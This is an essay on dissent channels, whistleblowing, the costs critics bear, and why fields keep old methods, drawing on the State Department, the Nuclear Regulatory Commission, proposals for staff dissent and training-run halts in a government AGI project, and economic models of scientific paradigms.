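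The State Department's rules now forbid reprisals, and its inspector general investigates misuse of the channel. The law may offer less protection than the rules do. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, cites the federal Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases, as calling it "untested" whether statutory protection covers the use of a dissent channel. Politicians can also discourage dissent without punishing anyone. Just after the travel ban, the White House reportedly warned State Department officials to quit if they disagreed with the president (New York Times, 31 January 2017, cited in *Stifling Dissent*).

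The travel ban message also exposed a problem with confidentiality. Officials who defend the channel say that private messages let people argue freely. But in The Foreign Service Journal, Holzer advises dissenters to build a community of like-minded colleagues, which Johnson would not tolerate from Ball. A message with a thousand signatures is harder to dismiss than the objections of one known dove, but it is almost impossible to keep secret.

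The channel still formally existed in 2026. In a January revision of its manual, the State Department (2026) exempted views sent through the "internal dissent channel" from its review of what employees communicate. But by then the administration had dismantled USAID, whose staff had been entitled to use the channel. Former USAID employees received the 2025 William R. Rivkin Award for a dissent cable, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes a recipient saying that the secretary of state had publicly denied the cable existed.

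The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, surveyed its active members in August and September 2026 and received 1,061 responses. In the resulting report, *Trust is Gone* (2026), some diplomats said that their reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. Others worried that the State Department would use AI to capture their emails. The union fiercely opposes the administration's changes, and members with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Still, people who are afraid to report bad news in ordinary cables are unlikely to send a formal objection to the secretary of state.

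### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of American nuclear power plants, has a procedure called the differing professional opinion. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares it with other government dissent channels. An employee who sees a problem, such as a potential safety failure in how a plant operates, can file an opinion. A panel of three reviews the case, ideally made up of experts on the technical issue from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal if they think the outcome fails to address the concern.

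Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report a dissent from those that try to resolve it. A reporting channel informs leaders of the disagreement but puts little obligation on them, while a resolution channel examines the disputed point and seeks agreement. The nuclear process is a resolution channel. The State Department's is closer to a reporting channel, although it requires a reply. Agencies tend to choose resolution channels for technical dissents.

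Longino's conditions suggest why. Nuclear engineers who disagree about whether a cooling system could fail can turn to calculations, test results and operating records that both sides accept as relevant. Blood and Nixon had no comparable way to settle whether friendship with Pakistan was worth more than protesting against the killings. A panel from outside the chain of command also improves equality of authority, since the employee's own manager does not judge the case. Uptake is therefore more likely than with a letter from the Policy Planning Staff, though a panel of colleagues can still share the agency's blind spots.

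### Copying the channels for AI

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a process like the nuclear one for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development. Her proposals draw on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

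Members of the technical teams, including contractors, could file a safety concern, and members of the project's internal audit team could serve as the panel. The project would offer each dissenter a surrogate to argue the case so the dissenter could stay anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this is important because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels, and retaliation has occasionally happened despite the rules. Nemeth's experiments suggest a possible drawback, since a surrogate, like an appointed dissenter, argues on request. It would presumably help if the panel knew that a real colleague held the view.

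She would also change the law. Existing protection for government contractors covers disclosures about "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which a researcher worried about an uncertain future risk might be unable to prove. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She also takes up POGO's recommendation that Congress write dissent channels into the Whistleblower Protection Act.

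An AI panel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent process could be weaker than the original for two reasons. First, the Commission oversees plants that other organisations run, whereas the AI panel would judge its own project's work, and a finding for the dissenter could delay the project. Hastings-Woodhouse herself expects the project's incentives to favour people who are less cautious about the danger. Second, although she argues that technical disputes suit a resolution process, she concedes that the science of evaluating AI models is still young. A panel can't easily resolve a dispute if its members have no agreed test for whether a model is dangerous.

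A panel would also be too slow for an emergency, so she proposes a separate route for urgent warnings. Her model is CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A fast warning can still be ignored, so Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes blocking power, which most dissent channels lack. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run, the process that produces a model. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have the final say. She recognises that someone might use this power to sabotage the project. As an alternative, she suggests letting staff request a pause,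 which the compliance or risk teams would have to review quickly. That would make sabotage less likely, but the engineer who saw the problem would again have only a right to comment.

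## What criticism costs the critic

Someone with a right to comment still has to decide whether to use it. Suppose a reform would be worth 1,000 units to a field, one researcher's criticism has a 5 per cent chance of bringing it about, and she would receive 1 per cent of the benefit. If she speaks, the field can expect to gain 50 units, but she can expect to gain only 0.5. If speaking would also set her career back by 5 units, she keeps quiet.

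A licence lowers that cost. If a protected post or a formal channel cuts it to 0.2, she comes out 0.3 ahead and speaks. But her criticism still has only a 5 per cent chance of success, because the licence doesn't make her colleagues more willing to change. This is one reason a field can have plenty of licensed criticism but little reform.

She also has little reason to argue her case well. Suppose another month spent gathering data or winning allies would double her chance of success to 10 per cent, at a loss to her of 1 unit. The field's expected gain would rise by 50 units, but hers would rise by only 0.5, so she doesn't do the work.

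The table compares a licence with two other ways of getting her to speak.

| Arrangement | Chance of reform | Critic's share | Cost to critic | Critic's expected net gain | Field's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 5% | 1% | 5 | −4.5, so she is silent | 0 |
| Licence | 5% | 1% | 0.2 | +0.3 | 50 |
| Reward for successful criticism | 5% | 12% | 5 | +1 | 50 |
| Decision-makers readier to act | 60% | 1% | 5 | +1 | 600 |

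All three get her to speak, but the field gains far more when decision-makers are readier to act.

These numbers are invented, but success can be rare even where speaking up is easy. Dell ran a website where employees could submit ideas and vote on them. UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) reports that staff had submitted more than 4,800 ideas and Dell had carried out about 150, or 3 per cent. One was a backlit keyboard for its notebook computers, which threatened nobody. Objections to how managers run the company would probably do worse. A credit union in the same article gave employees a way to submit ideas and also paid them extra for any it adopted.

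The calculation leaves out conscience. Someone who would give up 5 units to avoid feeling like a coward will speak whatever the odds.

### How managers rate people who object

Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas, distinguished challenging voice, in which employees try to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, in which they defend them. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), he found that managers saw the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas.

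Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises Burris's three studies. The first used data from store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants, where challengers got worse performance ratings and supporters got better ones. That result alone could mean that poor performers complain more. So in an experiment, Burris had 45 MBA students and working professionals play the manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In another experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply of a new music department for a small chain of bookshops. People who challenged again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

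The experiments were small and the participants were playing roles, but their results match the restaurant data. They also complicate the calculation above, which treats harm to the critic and the chance of success as separate. In Burris's studies, objecting damaged the critic's standing, and the critic's idea also met resistance. A licence that protects a critic's salary may not reduce that resistance.

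NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes a larger test by Troy Smith and colleagues. They surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks, and asked 528 American adults to imagine leading a company. In both studies, leaders saw employees who challenged the status quo as a threat to their leadership, and so gave them less power. Employees who also helped the leader a great deal, for example with a heavy workload, were an exception, because leaders did not feel threatened when they raised concerns.

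This looks much like Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit, earned here by helping. A friendly relationship may not be enough. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* describes a study whose researchers expected employees with strong ties to their managers to raise more concerns and get a better hearing. They found neither. Smith and colleagues measured how much power leaders gave their helpful critics, not whether leaders acted on what the critics said.

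The kind of objection matters too. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine pooled earlier research in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* and found that employees who suggested improvements tended to have better job performance, while those who pointed out problems tended to have worse. The correlation doesn't show which came first. But if managers do mark people down for reporting problems, risk officers and inspectors are in a difficult position, because most of what they report is problems.

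Many employees fear repercussions for speaking up. UT Austin cites a study of 260 people from various industries in which 70 per cent had hesitated to raise problems or suggest improvements for this reason. In another study, only 51 per cent of employees at a large multinational said they felt safe speaking up most of the time.

### What whistleblowers pay

An ordinary critic who annoys his manager risks a poor rating or a smaller role, but a whistleblower can lose much more. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered fifteen industries.

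Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, made little or no difference to the careers of 23 to 40 per cent, and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Beri and Baker give ranges because they could not classify every case. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats.

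Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded. This could bias the figures in either direction. Someone who lost his job for a report that achieved nothing would not be on the lists, so the true harm may be greater. But retaliation also makes a good news story, so the lists may contain too many people who suffered it. With only 30 cases, each one moves the result by more than three percentage points. Their example of someone whose career benefited is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after the case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. She did not work for the company, so her example is little help to an employee worried about speaking up.

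An economist who criticises a standard method in a journal faces different odds. The study is more useful for showing how internal criticism can lead to whistleblowing. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation. At least 25 made their last report to someone outside, so at least ten of the fifteen who began internally later went outside. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. An institution that listens politely to its critics but does nothing may therefore turn some of them into whistleblowers.

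At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others such as a grudge or the hope of money. This roughly matches the payoff calculation's prediction, since when the expected personal gain is tiny and the harm to the critic is great, most people who still speak up should care about something besides their own gain. However, the sample includes only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many people with equally strong morals stayed silent.

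### Who can afford to object

If criticism is risky for the critic, the critics will not be a random sample of the people who have objections. Stuart Birks, writing about economics, thought the most outspoken were students not yet committed to the field and ageing academics with little left to lose. He wrote in *In support of whistleblowers* that mid-career academics may feel obliged to follow the crowd even when they believe something else, because they worry about their jobs and promotion. This was one economist's impression, and he offered no count.

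Reporting research misconduct is closer to whistleblowing than to ordinary criticism. *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* found in a survey that professors had reported 67 per cent of the cases they witnessed, compared with 37 per cent for associate professors, 35 per cent for postdoctoral researchers and 39 per cent for doctoral students and teaching assistants. Willingness to report does not seem to rise steadily with job security, since associate professors reported no larger a share of cases than students did. The sample was small, and the survey could not separate the effect of rank from that of age.

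Junior researchers may also stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. Future Campus' *Reporting unethical research* describes surveys of early-career scientists in Australia in 2019 and 2021. More than half did not believe that anyone would act on a complaint about unethical research, and many feared negative consequences if they made one. Reducing those consequences would remove the fear but not the belief that no one would act.

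People who are about to leave have less to lose by criticising. A manager at the credit union told UT Austin about an employee who waited until the last day of work to complain to her, because the employee hadn't felt safe before then. Some researchers at AI labs have likewise saved their sharpest public criticism until they resigned. But people who plan to leave may also stop caring well before their last day. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) found that the intention to leave was related to speaking up among 499 restaurant managers, and treated that intention as a sign of psychological detachment.

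Who criticises affects how much the criticism can achieve. Students can speak freely, but they do not hire anyone or edit journals. A departing employee can describe a problem accurately but will not be there to help fix it. Senior professors are better placed because they have security and influence, but they have also spent the longest working with the methods that need criticising.

A critic who stays in a field has to learn how to keep the licence to criticise. According to the blog post *Only positive reinforcement for researchers in some fields* (2022), researchers in human–computer interaction and data visualisation can criticise published work in peer review and in questions after a conference talk, but risk moral judgement for being non-inclusive or "gate-keeping" if they do so elsewhere in public. A sensible young researcher will conclude that complaining about the field in general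 is safer than saying in public which paper is wrong.

Some subjects can damage a critic's reputation whatever tone he takes. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), which draws lessons from the controversy over cold fusion, describes a "reputation trap" in which concern for reputation stops scientists from listening to mavericks. It argues that this is most dangerous when the stakes are high, because even an unlikely claim may then deserve attention. A licensed critic who wants to keep his audience has good reason to avoid such subjects.

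Rules about tone can also protect people. A presidential column for the Association for Psychological Science complained that critics of research methods had insulted colleagues and questioned their motives. It reported that graduate students had left academia and that assistant professors were afraid to come up for tenure. The column gave no numbers, and many of those who left probably had several reasons. But if harsh critics do drive junior people away, criticism harms others as well as the critic, and a field has a fair reason to discourage harshness. However, a powerful person can also call an accurate criticism uncivil.

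### Private agreement and sudden change

A critic who seems alone may have many silent supporters. The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of silence preference falsification, which he defined as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private one (quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*). *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and sixteen months later he had fled.

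In Kuran's model, people weigh reputation and integrity when choosing which side to support in public. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments that follow from taking a side, and integrity matters because misrepresenting one's own view is unpleasant. Kuran left out the benefits of the political outcome because one ordinary person has almost no influence on it and so takes it as given. This amounts to treating the critic's 0.5 units in the payoff calculation as zero.

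The reputational reward for joining a side grows as more people join it, so each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, wholeheartedly favours the opposition in private, but nobody says so in public. This silence can last indefinitely. But if people came to expect that more than 15 per cent would side with the opposition, the most committed would declare their support, others would follow, and eventually everyone would switch.

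In Kuran's model, a shift in private opinion can prepare for such a change, but the change cannot start until something also alters people's expectations or the rewards for taking a side. So a critic might persuade half the people in a field and see no sign of it for years.

Very small differences between people can determine whether criticism spreads. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. Suppose ten researchers all privately think their field's standard method is flawed. The first will say so alone, the second will once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up criticising the method. If the second researcher is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, nobody follows the first, who then looks like a crank while the other nine seem content with the method.

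Colleagues who doubt a method may not count a licensed critic when they judge how many others share their doubts. *Moral Inversion* (2026) models a related problem, in which everyone knows that people get a reward for endorsing a view, and this changes what later observers can learn from an endorsement. If an employer pays someone to object, colleagues may likewise learn little from his objection about what anyone else thinks. They could learn more from an unexpected complaint by a respected user of the method.

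Direct evidence of hidden agreement in technical fields is harder to find. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a theoretical model in which scientists with some desire to conform can all end up using the worse of two options, even though some secretly believe the other is better. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about legal challenges to particle colliders, includes a suggestive real case. Francesco Calogero criticised an official assessment of whether an American collider could cause a catastrophe. He thanked several colleagues without naming them, because he did not want to associate them with the view that the machine might be dangerous. This shows that he thought the association could hurt them, but not how many physicists agreed with him.

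Silence can last so long that few people still privately agree with the critic. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models a group whose members lose the ability to judge routines unless they keep questioning them. Colleagues cannot see the motive behind a question. They take it for ordinary diligence where questions are common, but where questions are rare they take it for opposition and withdraw their cooperation. Fewer people then do the questioning that maintains their judgement.

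In Galindo-Silva's model, protecting dissenters immediately brings out whatever independent judgement already exists. Rebuilding that judgement takes longer, because members revise their habits only occasionally. If the dissenters are not competent enough, protecting them can do harm at first. Galindo-Silva offers no data from real organisations, but the argument gives a reason why a new dissent channel might disappoint in an institution that has punished questions for decades.

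Kuran's theory is easy to abuse because any critic can claim a silent majority, and a sudden change afterwards will seem to prove that it was there all along. Kuran warned that such upheavals look inevitable in hindsight. But he also defined a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, which suggests that a field could use an anonymous poll to check whether researchers trust a standard method as much as they say they do. If most don't, publishing the result might be enough to start the change.

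### Can criticism pay?

Some critics do well. Whistleblowing helped the careers of at least five of the people in Beri and Baker's sample, and employees who suggest improvements tend to be good performers. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* notes that earlier researchers found both good and bad outcomes for employees who speak to their managers. For academics, a striking attack on a popular method can also bring citations, invitations and recognition outside the field, rewards that restaurant managers lack.

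It is hard to say how often criticism damages the critic's career. Famous critics are a poor guide, because those whose criticism ended their careers rarely become famous. A fair test would compare critics with equally able colleagues who kept quiet, but such data are scarce. In *A toast to the error detectors*, Vazire (2020) called on scientists to make 2020 the year they valued the people who keep science self-correcting, which suggests she thought they did not already do so.

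Prizes often come too late to protect the critics who win them. James Thomson's article on Vietnam won a prize after he had left the government, and the USAID staff who won the Rivkin Award had already lost their agency. Such prizes may encourage others to speak, but few people would risk a career for a small chance of winning one.

Rewards can also encourage the wrong kind of criticism. Suppose the researcher whose attack would do 5 units of harm to her career can expect to gain 6 units of reputation from publishing it. She will publish even if it has no chance of changing anything, because her reward depends on attention. She also gains more by choosing a famous target and a memorable title than by spending a year helping colleagues use a better method, which few people outside her department would notice.

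## Why practitioners who accept a criticism keep their old methods

A critic who speaks up because she expects to benefit may convince other practitioners and still not change how they work. They have usually spent years learning the methods she criticises, and many keep using them, perhaps for good reasons.

### Sunk costs, foolish and sensible

Suppose a researcher has spent five years mastering a statistical technique that she now thinks is second-rate. If she keeps using it because dropping it would waste those five years, she commits the sunk-cost fallacy. The years are gone whichever technique she uses next, so they give her no reason to keep using the old one.

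A researcher who accepts a criticism of her technique may still keep using it because five years of training have made her fast with it. Say a paper takes her 4 months with the old technique, while the new one would take 12 months to learn and then 3 months a paper. If she expects to write ten more papers, they will take 40 months with the old technique and 42 with the new one, so keeping the old one saves two months. If she expects to write twenty, switching saves eight months. This comparison counts only future time, and her training matters because it reduces the time she will need for each paper with the old technique.

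A practitioner's skills, reputation, data and equipment are a sunk investment if she has committed them to one method and they would be worth less under another. An observer can't easily tell whether she is being foolish or sensible in protecting that investment. One test is to offer her free retraining during paid hours. If she still refuses, the cost of retraining was not what held her back, though she may have other reasons, such as doubts about how colleagues will receive the new work.

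The economist David Colander of Middlebury College said in Remapping Debate's *Mainstream economists on the defensive* (2012) that people who have spent years learning something won't want to change because "it will lower the value of their human capital". Economists use "human capital" to mean skills that earn their owner an income.

Colander's remark covers the loss of standing as well as the effort of retraining. If a whole field moves to a new method, an expert in the old one loses standing even if she never retrains, because fewer students want to learn from her and fewer editors want her opinion. So she has a reason to put off switching and to oppose her colleagues' switching too. Colander was talking about the economists who decide what undergraduates learn, and he expected any change to come from outside the profession.

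Valerie Ramey, another economist in the article, accepted a criticism but didn't act on it. Ramey, who then chaired the economics department at the University of California San Diego, told Remapping Debate that students would be better off hearing more about schools of thought outside the mainstream. Asked why she didn't teach them, she replied, "Because I was never taught them." She said understanding these schools well enough to teach them would take a lot of time, which was probably part of the reason it fell to the bottom of the list.

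The same lack of training can pass from one generation to the next. Several of the economists regretted that courses on economic history and the history of economic thought had disappeared, and Ben Polak of Yale called it "a tragedy". But graduate schools had trained so few people in these subjects that departments had trouble finding anyone to teach them. The article draws on more than a dozen interviews and belongs to a series that took the critics' side. Interviews may also overstate how common Ramey's explanation is, because it is easier to tell a reporter that one lacks the training than that one doesn't care.

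### The price of changing direction

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has tried to measure how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes it sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow one, such as brain tumours in children. Scientists whose earlier work was far from that topic had to change more to compete. By looking at who applied, Myers could infer how much money offset a given amount of change.

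*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) reports that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for taking on a project that differs by 30 per cent from their previous work. None of the NIH's common grants is that large. Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

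These figures are amounts of research funding, which scientists can't spend on themselves, and they apply to changes of topic. A biologist can start studying a new disease and keep all her old methods, and adopting a better statistical test may cost far less than redirecting a laboratory. The estimate shows that switching topics can be very expensive, but it doesn't show what any particular reform would cost. A change can also be worth making even if it is expensive. Myers (2020) adds in *The Elasticity of Science* that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

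Scientists who change direction may also lose some of their audience. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee's report, summarises a study in which research had less impact the further scientists moved from their past work. The referee praised the data but thought the timing of rewards or shifts in journals' preferences might explain some of the pattern.

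Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists explicitly to change direction. Funders pay for results, so a scientist who spends a year learning has little to report.

### Convincing the referees

A researcher also needs the approval of referees, the other experts in her field whom journals ask to judge each paper, and they may prefer either method. A simple model shows how this can stop her from changing methods even when she accepts the criticism.

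Suppose a share x of referees judge by the new standard and the rest by the old one. A paper that uses the new method earns its author v if the referees judge by the new standard, and nothing otherwise. A paper that uses the old method earns w if the referees judge by the old standard. Retraining costs c, spread over the papers she still expects to write. She gains by switching when

vx − c > w(1 − x), which is the same as x > (w + c) / (v + w).

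Suppose a paper is worth 10 to a practitioner if it uses the new method and the referee judges by the new standard, 6 if it uses the old method and the referee judges by the old standard, and nothing if the method and standard don't match. If the effort of retraining subtracts 2 from the value of switching, then switching is worthwhile only if more than 50 per cent of referees judge by the new standard. If no retraining were needed, the threshold would be 37.5 per cent.

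Now suppose a critic has convinced 40 per cent of referees. An author who switches to the new method can expect 10 × 0.4 − 2 = 2, and one who keeps the old method can expect 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, so everyone keeps the old method. Even the convinced referees face these odds when they submit their own papers, so they may sincerely praise the new method and still use the old one.

The table shows what would make the same 40 per cent sufficient.

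| Situation | v | w | c | Share of referees needed | Is 40% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% | No |
| Free retraining | 10 | 6 | 0 | 37.5% | Yes |
| A journal rule makes old-method papers less rewarding | 10 | 2 | 2 | 33% | Yes |
| Papers using the new method earn more | 15 | 6 | 2 | 38% | Yes |

Critics mostly try to raise x by giving talks and writing articles. In this example, they could achieve as much by writing software that makes the new method easy to learn, or by persuading one editor to change a journal's rules, as some editors in psychology and medicine have done. These jobs require different skills from criticism, and changing a journal's rules also requires authority that a critic with only a right to comment does not have.

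The model differs from Timur Kuran's account of hidden opinion, in which people conceal their doubts and an anonymous poll could start a sudden change. In the model, referees convinced by the criticism can say so in print, but practice does not change because they are a minority, and a poll would only confirm this.

A doctoral student, unlike her supervisor, has to learn a method anyway, so if the two are equally hard to learn, choosing the new one takes no extra work. She chooses it if more than 37.5 per cent of referees are convinced, so at 40 per cent she picks the new method while her supervisor keeps the old one. The field could then change as older members retire, even if none of them switches. This depends on the student finding someone who can teach her the new method and, later, someone who will hire her.

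The payoffs are invented, and real researchers can get around the problem by sending a paper to a journal whose referees share their standard, or by reporting results from both methods. The model also leaves out which method is better. Since v and w measure only rewards to the author, a fashionable bad method would spread exactly as a good one would.

### When a new generation is not enough

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experimental evidence slows the weeding out of false theories in the social sciences but does not prevent it. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) built a model in which a lack of strong evidence can prevent false theories from being weeded out, even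 as new generations replace old ones.

In the model, a field has two competing paradigms, which are shared frameworks that guide what scientists study and how they explain it. The Better paradigm describes the world more accurately than the Worse one, but nobody knows which is which. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their adviser's paradigm for life. When a student comes up for tenure, a randomly chosen tenured scientist judges the case. Successful candidates train their own students, and the others leave academia.

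Better candidates tend to produce better research, but skill and luck also matter, so even an unbiased evaluator makes mistakes. Akerlof and Michaillat call the chance that an unbiased evaluator rejects a Worse candidate the field's power, borrowing the statistical term for the chance that a test rejects a false hypothesis. They also assume that evaluators favour candidates from their own paradigm, which they call homophilous bias.

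Suppose unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60 per cent of Better candidates and 50 per cent of Worse ones, so the field's power is 50 per cent. Now add a bias that makes each kind of mistake one fifth less likely for Better evaluators and one fifth more likely for Worse ones. Better evaluators then give tenure to 68 per cent of Better candidates and 40 per cent of Worse ones, while Worse evaluators give it to 52 per cent of Better candidates and 60 per cent of Worse ones, so the outcome depends on which kind of evaluator does most of the judging.

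| Better scientists' share of tenured posts | Power | Better candidates who get tenure | Worse candidates who get tenure | What happens to the Better share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 53.6% | 58.0% | It shrinks towards zero |
| 22.2% | 50% | 55.6% | 55.6% | It stays put, but any nudge moves it away |
| 40% | 50% | 58.4% | 52.0% | It grows towards 100% |
| 10% | 55% | 53.6% | 52.2% | It grows towards 100% |

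If σ is the Better share, it changes at the rate λσ(1 − σ)J, where λ is the rate at which each tenured scientist trains students and J is the gap between the two tenure rates. The sign of J therefore decides which paradigm wins. Write α for an unbiased evaluator's chance of refusing a Better candidate, β for the chance of passing a Worse one, and ε for the bias. The tipping point is then

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))].

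With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, this gives the 22.2 per cent in the table. Without bias, Better candidates always get tenure more often, so their paradigm always wins, though more slowly when power is low. Friedman was right about this case. With bias and low power, a true theory that starts with few supporters can die out, even though its supporters are as biased as their opponents and do better research.

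In the last row of the table, raising power from 50 to 55 per cent reverses the outcome for a field in which only a tenth of tenured scientists hold the Better view. Evaluators have become slightly better at spotting weak work, though nobody has changed their mind. A critic who develops a better test for weak work may therefore achieve more than one who makes another good argument.

Akerlof and Michaillat find the same pattern in history. Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543 but won few converts for almost a century. Belief in his system spread rapidly only after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes revealed moons around Jupiter and phases of Venus that the old system could hardly explain.

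Medicine had a different problem, because doctors had good tests and ignored them. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients whom doctors had bled in the first four days of illness with patients bled later. The early group had a 76 per cent higher death rate. An American reviewer called his book one of the most important medical works of the century, but it hardly changed practice. Doctors kept bleeding patients, and a leading textbook still recommended a form of bloodletting for some patients in 1942.

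Radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer, is the clearest example of sunk investment. Trainees became breast-cancer surgeons by showing that they could perform it. In 1961 George Crile published figures showing that patients lived no longer after it than after much smaller operations, but in 1968 radical mastectomy still made up 86 per cent of surgical treatments for the disease. A large randomised trial began more than ten years after Crile's article, despite fierce opposition from leading surgeons, and confirmed his findings in 1981.

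Akerlof and Michaillat report that their result holds under several changes to the model, such as having committees decide on tenure or letting Better scientists train more students. They also suggest that the process could work through journals and grants, since published researchers go on to referee. If so, the share of referees who judge by a new standard could fall even while its supporters have the better evidence. *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, extends the argument to hierarchical organisations, where biased promotion can leave people with mistaken views at the top.

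The weakest assumption in Akerlof and Michaillat's model is that no tenured scientist ever changes sides, so the model can't describe someone like Ramey, who agrees with the critics but doesn't act on it. If enough tenured scientists switched when they saw better evidence, a true theory could still prevail. Akerlof and Michaillat also did not estimate the bias or the power of any real field, and they chose their historical cases knowing that the newcomers were right. Cases in which biased incumbents kept out challengers who were wrong would make the same bias look useful.

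### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Whether Copernicus would have won acceptance sooner with different colleagues is hard to settle. The deaths of leading figures offer a cleaner test of colleagues' influence, because their timing usually has nothing to do with the state of the field.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half were 61 or younger. An algorithm took each article that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life and found other articles, by any author, on closely related topics. Each cluster counted as a subfield, for a total of 3,076. Azoulay and colleagues compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were alive, and checked that the two groups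 had followed the same trends before the deaths.

After a star scientist died, the number of articles by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. This increase kept growing, and after five years it fully offset the decline. NIH grants followed much the same pattern.

The increase was concentrated in important work. Outsiders published an estimated 38 per cent more articles that ended up in the top 1 per cent by citations, but no more of the least cited articles. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, so the star's old rivals were not simply taking over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they cited more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's work.

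In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on NIH funding panels and only three had edited journals, so they probably weren't blocking outsiders directly. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a luminary was enough to deter outsiders. The deaths of more highly cited stars increased outsiders' articles by about 13 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for less cited stars, though the second figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

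After a star scientist dies, the star's collaborators may still limit outsiders' entry into the subfield. When the most eminent stars died, outsiders' output rose by about 14 per cent in subfields where fewer of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, and did not measurably rise where more had. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons show only correlations, because subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ in other ways.

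Outsiders published a little over three articles a year in an average subfield, so the main effect, an 8.6 per cent rise, is about one extra article every three or four years. But the subfields are tiny and a typical star had several, so small changes in each could add up.

These results support part of the entrenchment account. Leading scientists seem to keep newcomers away, and some subfields change direction because new people arrive. But Azoulay and colleagues did not measure whether the stars or their collaborators would have adopted the new ideas. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do, which fits poorly with a model in which nobody converts.

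Stars who died relatively young accounted for most of the effect, and the deaths of older ones made little difference. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem is simply old scientists clinging to old methods, since the deaths of the oldest should then have opened up the most room. A possible explanation is that a scientist of 50 at the height of her powers deters more competitors than one of 75.

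The study also does not show that the stars were wrong, or that science as a whole did better without them. The new articles rarely overturned what the subfield already believed. The researchers who wrote them did not publish more overall, so at least some of these articles replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they declined to draw policy conclusions and added that a field in its early years may benefit from gatekeepers who keep everyone working from shared assumptions.

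### Why resistance can be sound

Established researchers also have a good general reason to distrust new methods: most proposed replacements are worse than what they would replace. A widely used method has survived years of people finding its faults, whereas a new one has usually been used mainly by its inventors, on problems that suit it.

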